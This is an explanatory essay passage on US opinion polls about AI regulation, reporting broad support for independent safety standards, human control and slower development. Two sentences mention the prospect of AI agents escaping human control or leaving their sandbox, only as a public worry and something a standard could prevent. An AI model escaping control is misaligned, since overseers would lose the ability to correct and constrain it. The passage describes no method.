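Large majorities of Americans want somebody other than AI companies to set limits on AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 91% said guardrails for AI were very or somewhat important. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, which may explain why people want the standards to be independent. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

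The Bryson Gillette survey had similar results a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which published it, reports that nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. On the question of who should decide on that development, AI companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations.

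In the AP-NORC poll from October 2026, about 8 in 10 adults wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to make protecting workers a priority. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that most Democrats and most Republicans supported both. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

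People also want to keep control of much smaller decisions. Rutgers University found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans and parole without human supervision. That is a sensible precaution against gradual loss of control. But when the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about economic disruption or AI escaping human control, they leaned towards economic disruption.

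Neither Quinnipiac nor the Associated Press breaks down support for regulation by type of fear, so we can't compare people who worry more about human users with those who worry more about autonomous agents. But Quinnipiac's totals limit how far apart the two groups can be. Only 14% of adults didn't support independent standards. Even if all of them were among the 33% who worried more about agents, 58% of that group (19 of the 33 percentage points) would still support the standards. By the same calculation, support is at least 73% among the 52% who worried more about human users.

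A majority of each group therefore wants independent standards, whichever danger worries them more. That makes sense because a standard could require a company both to refuse to help criminals and to keep its agents inside their sandbox. The groups might disagree more if a pollster asked whether to spend the next billion dollars on catching criminals who use AI or on inspecting the labs that build it.
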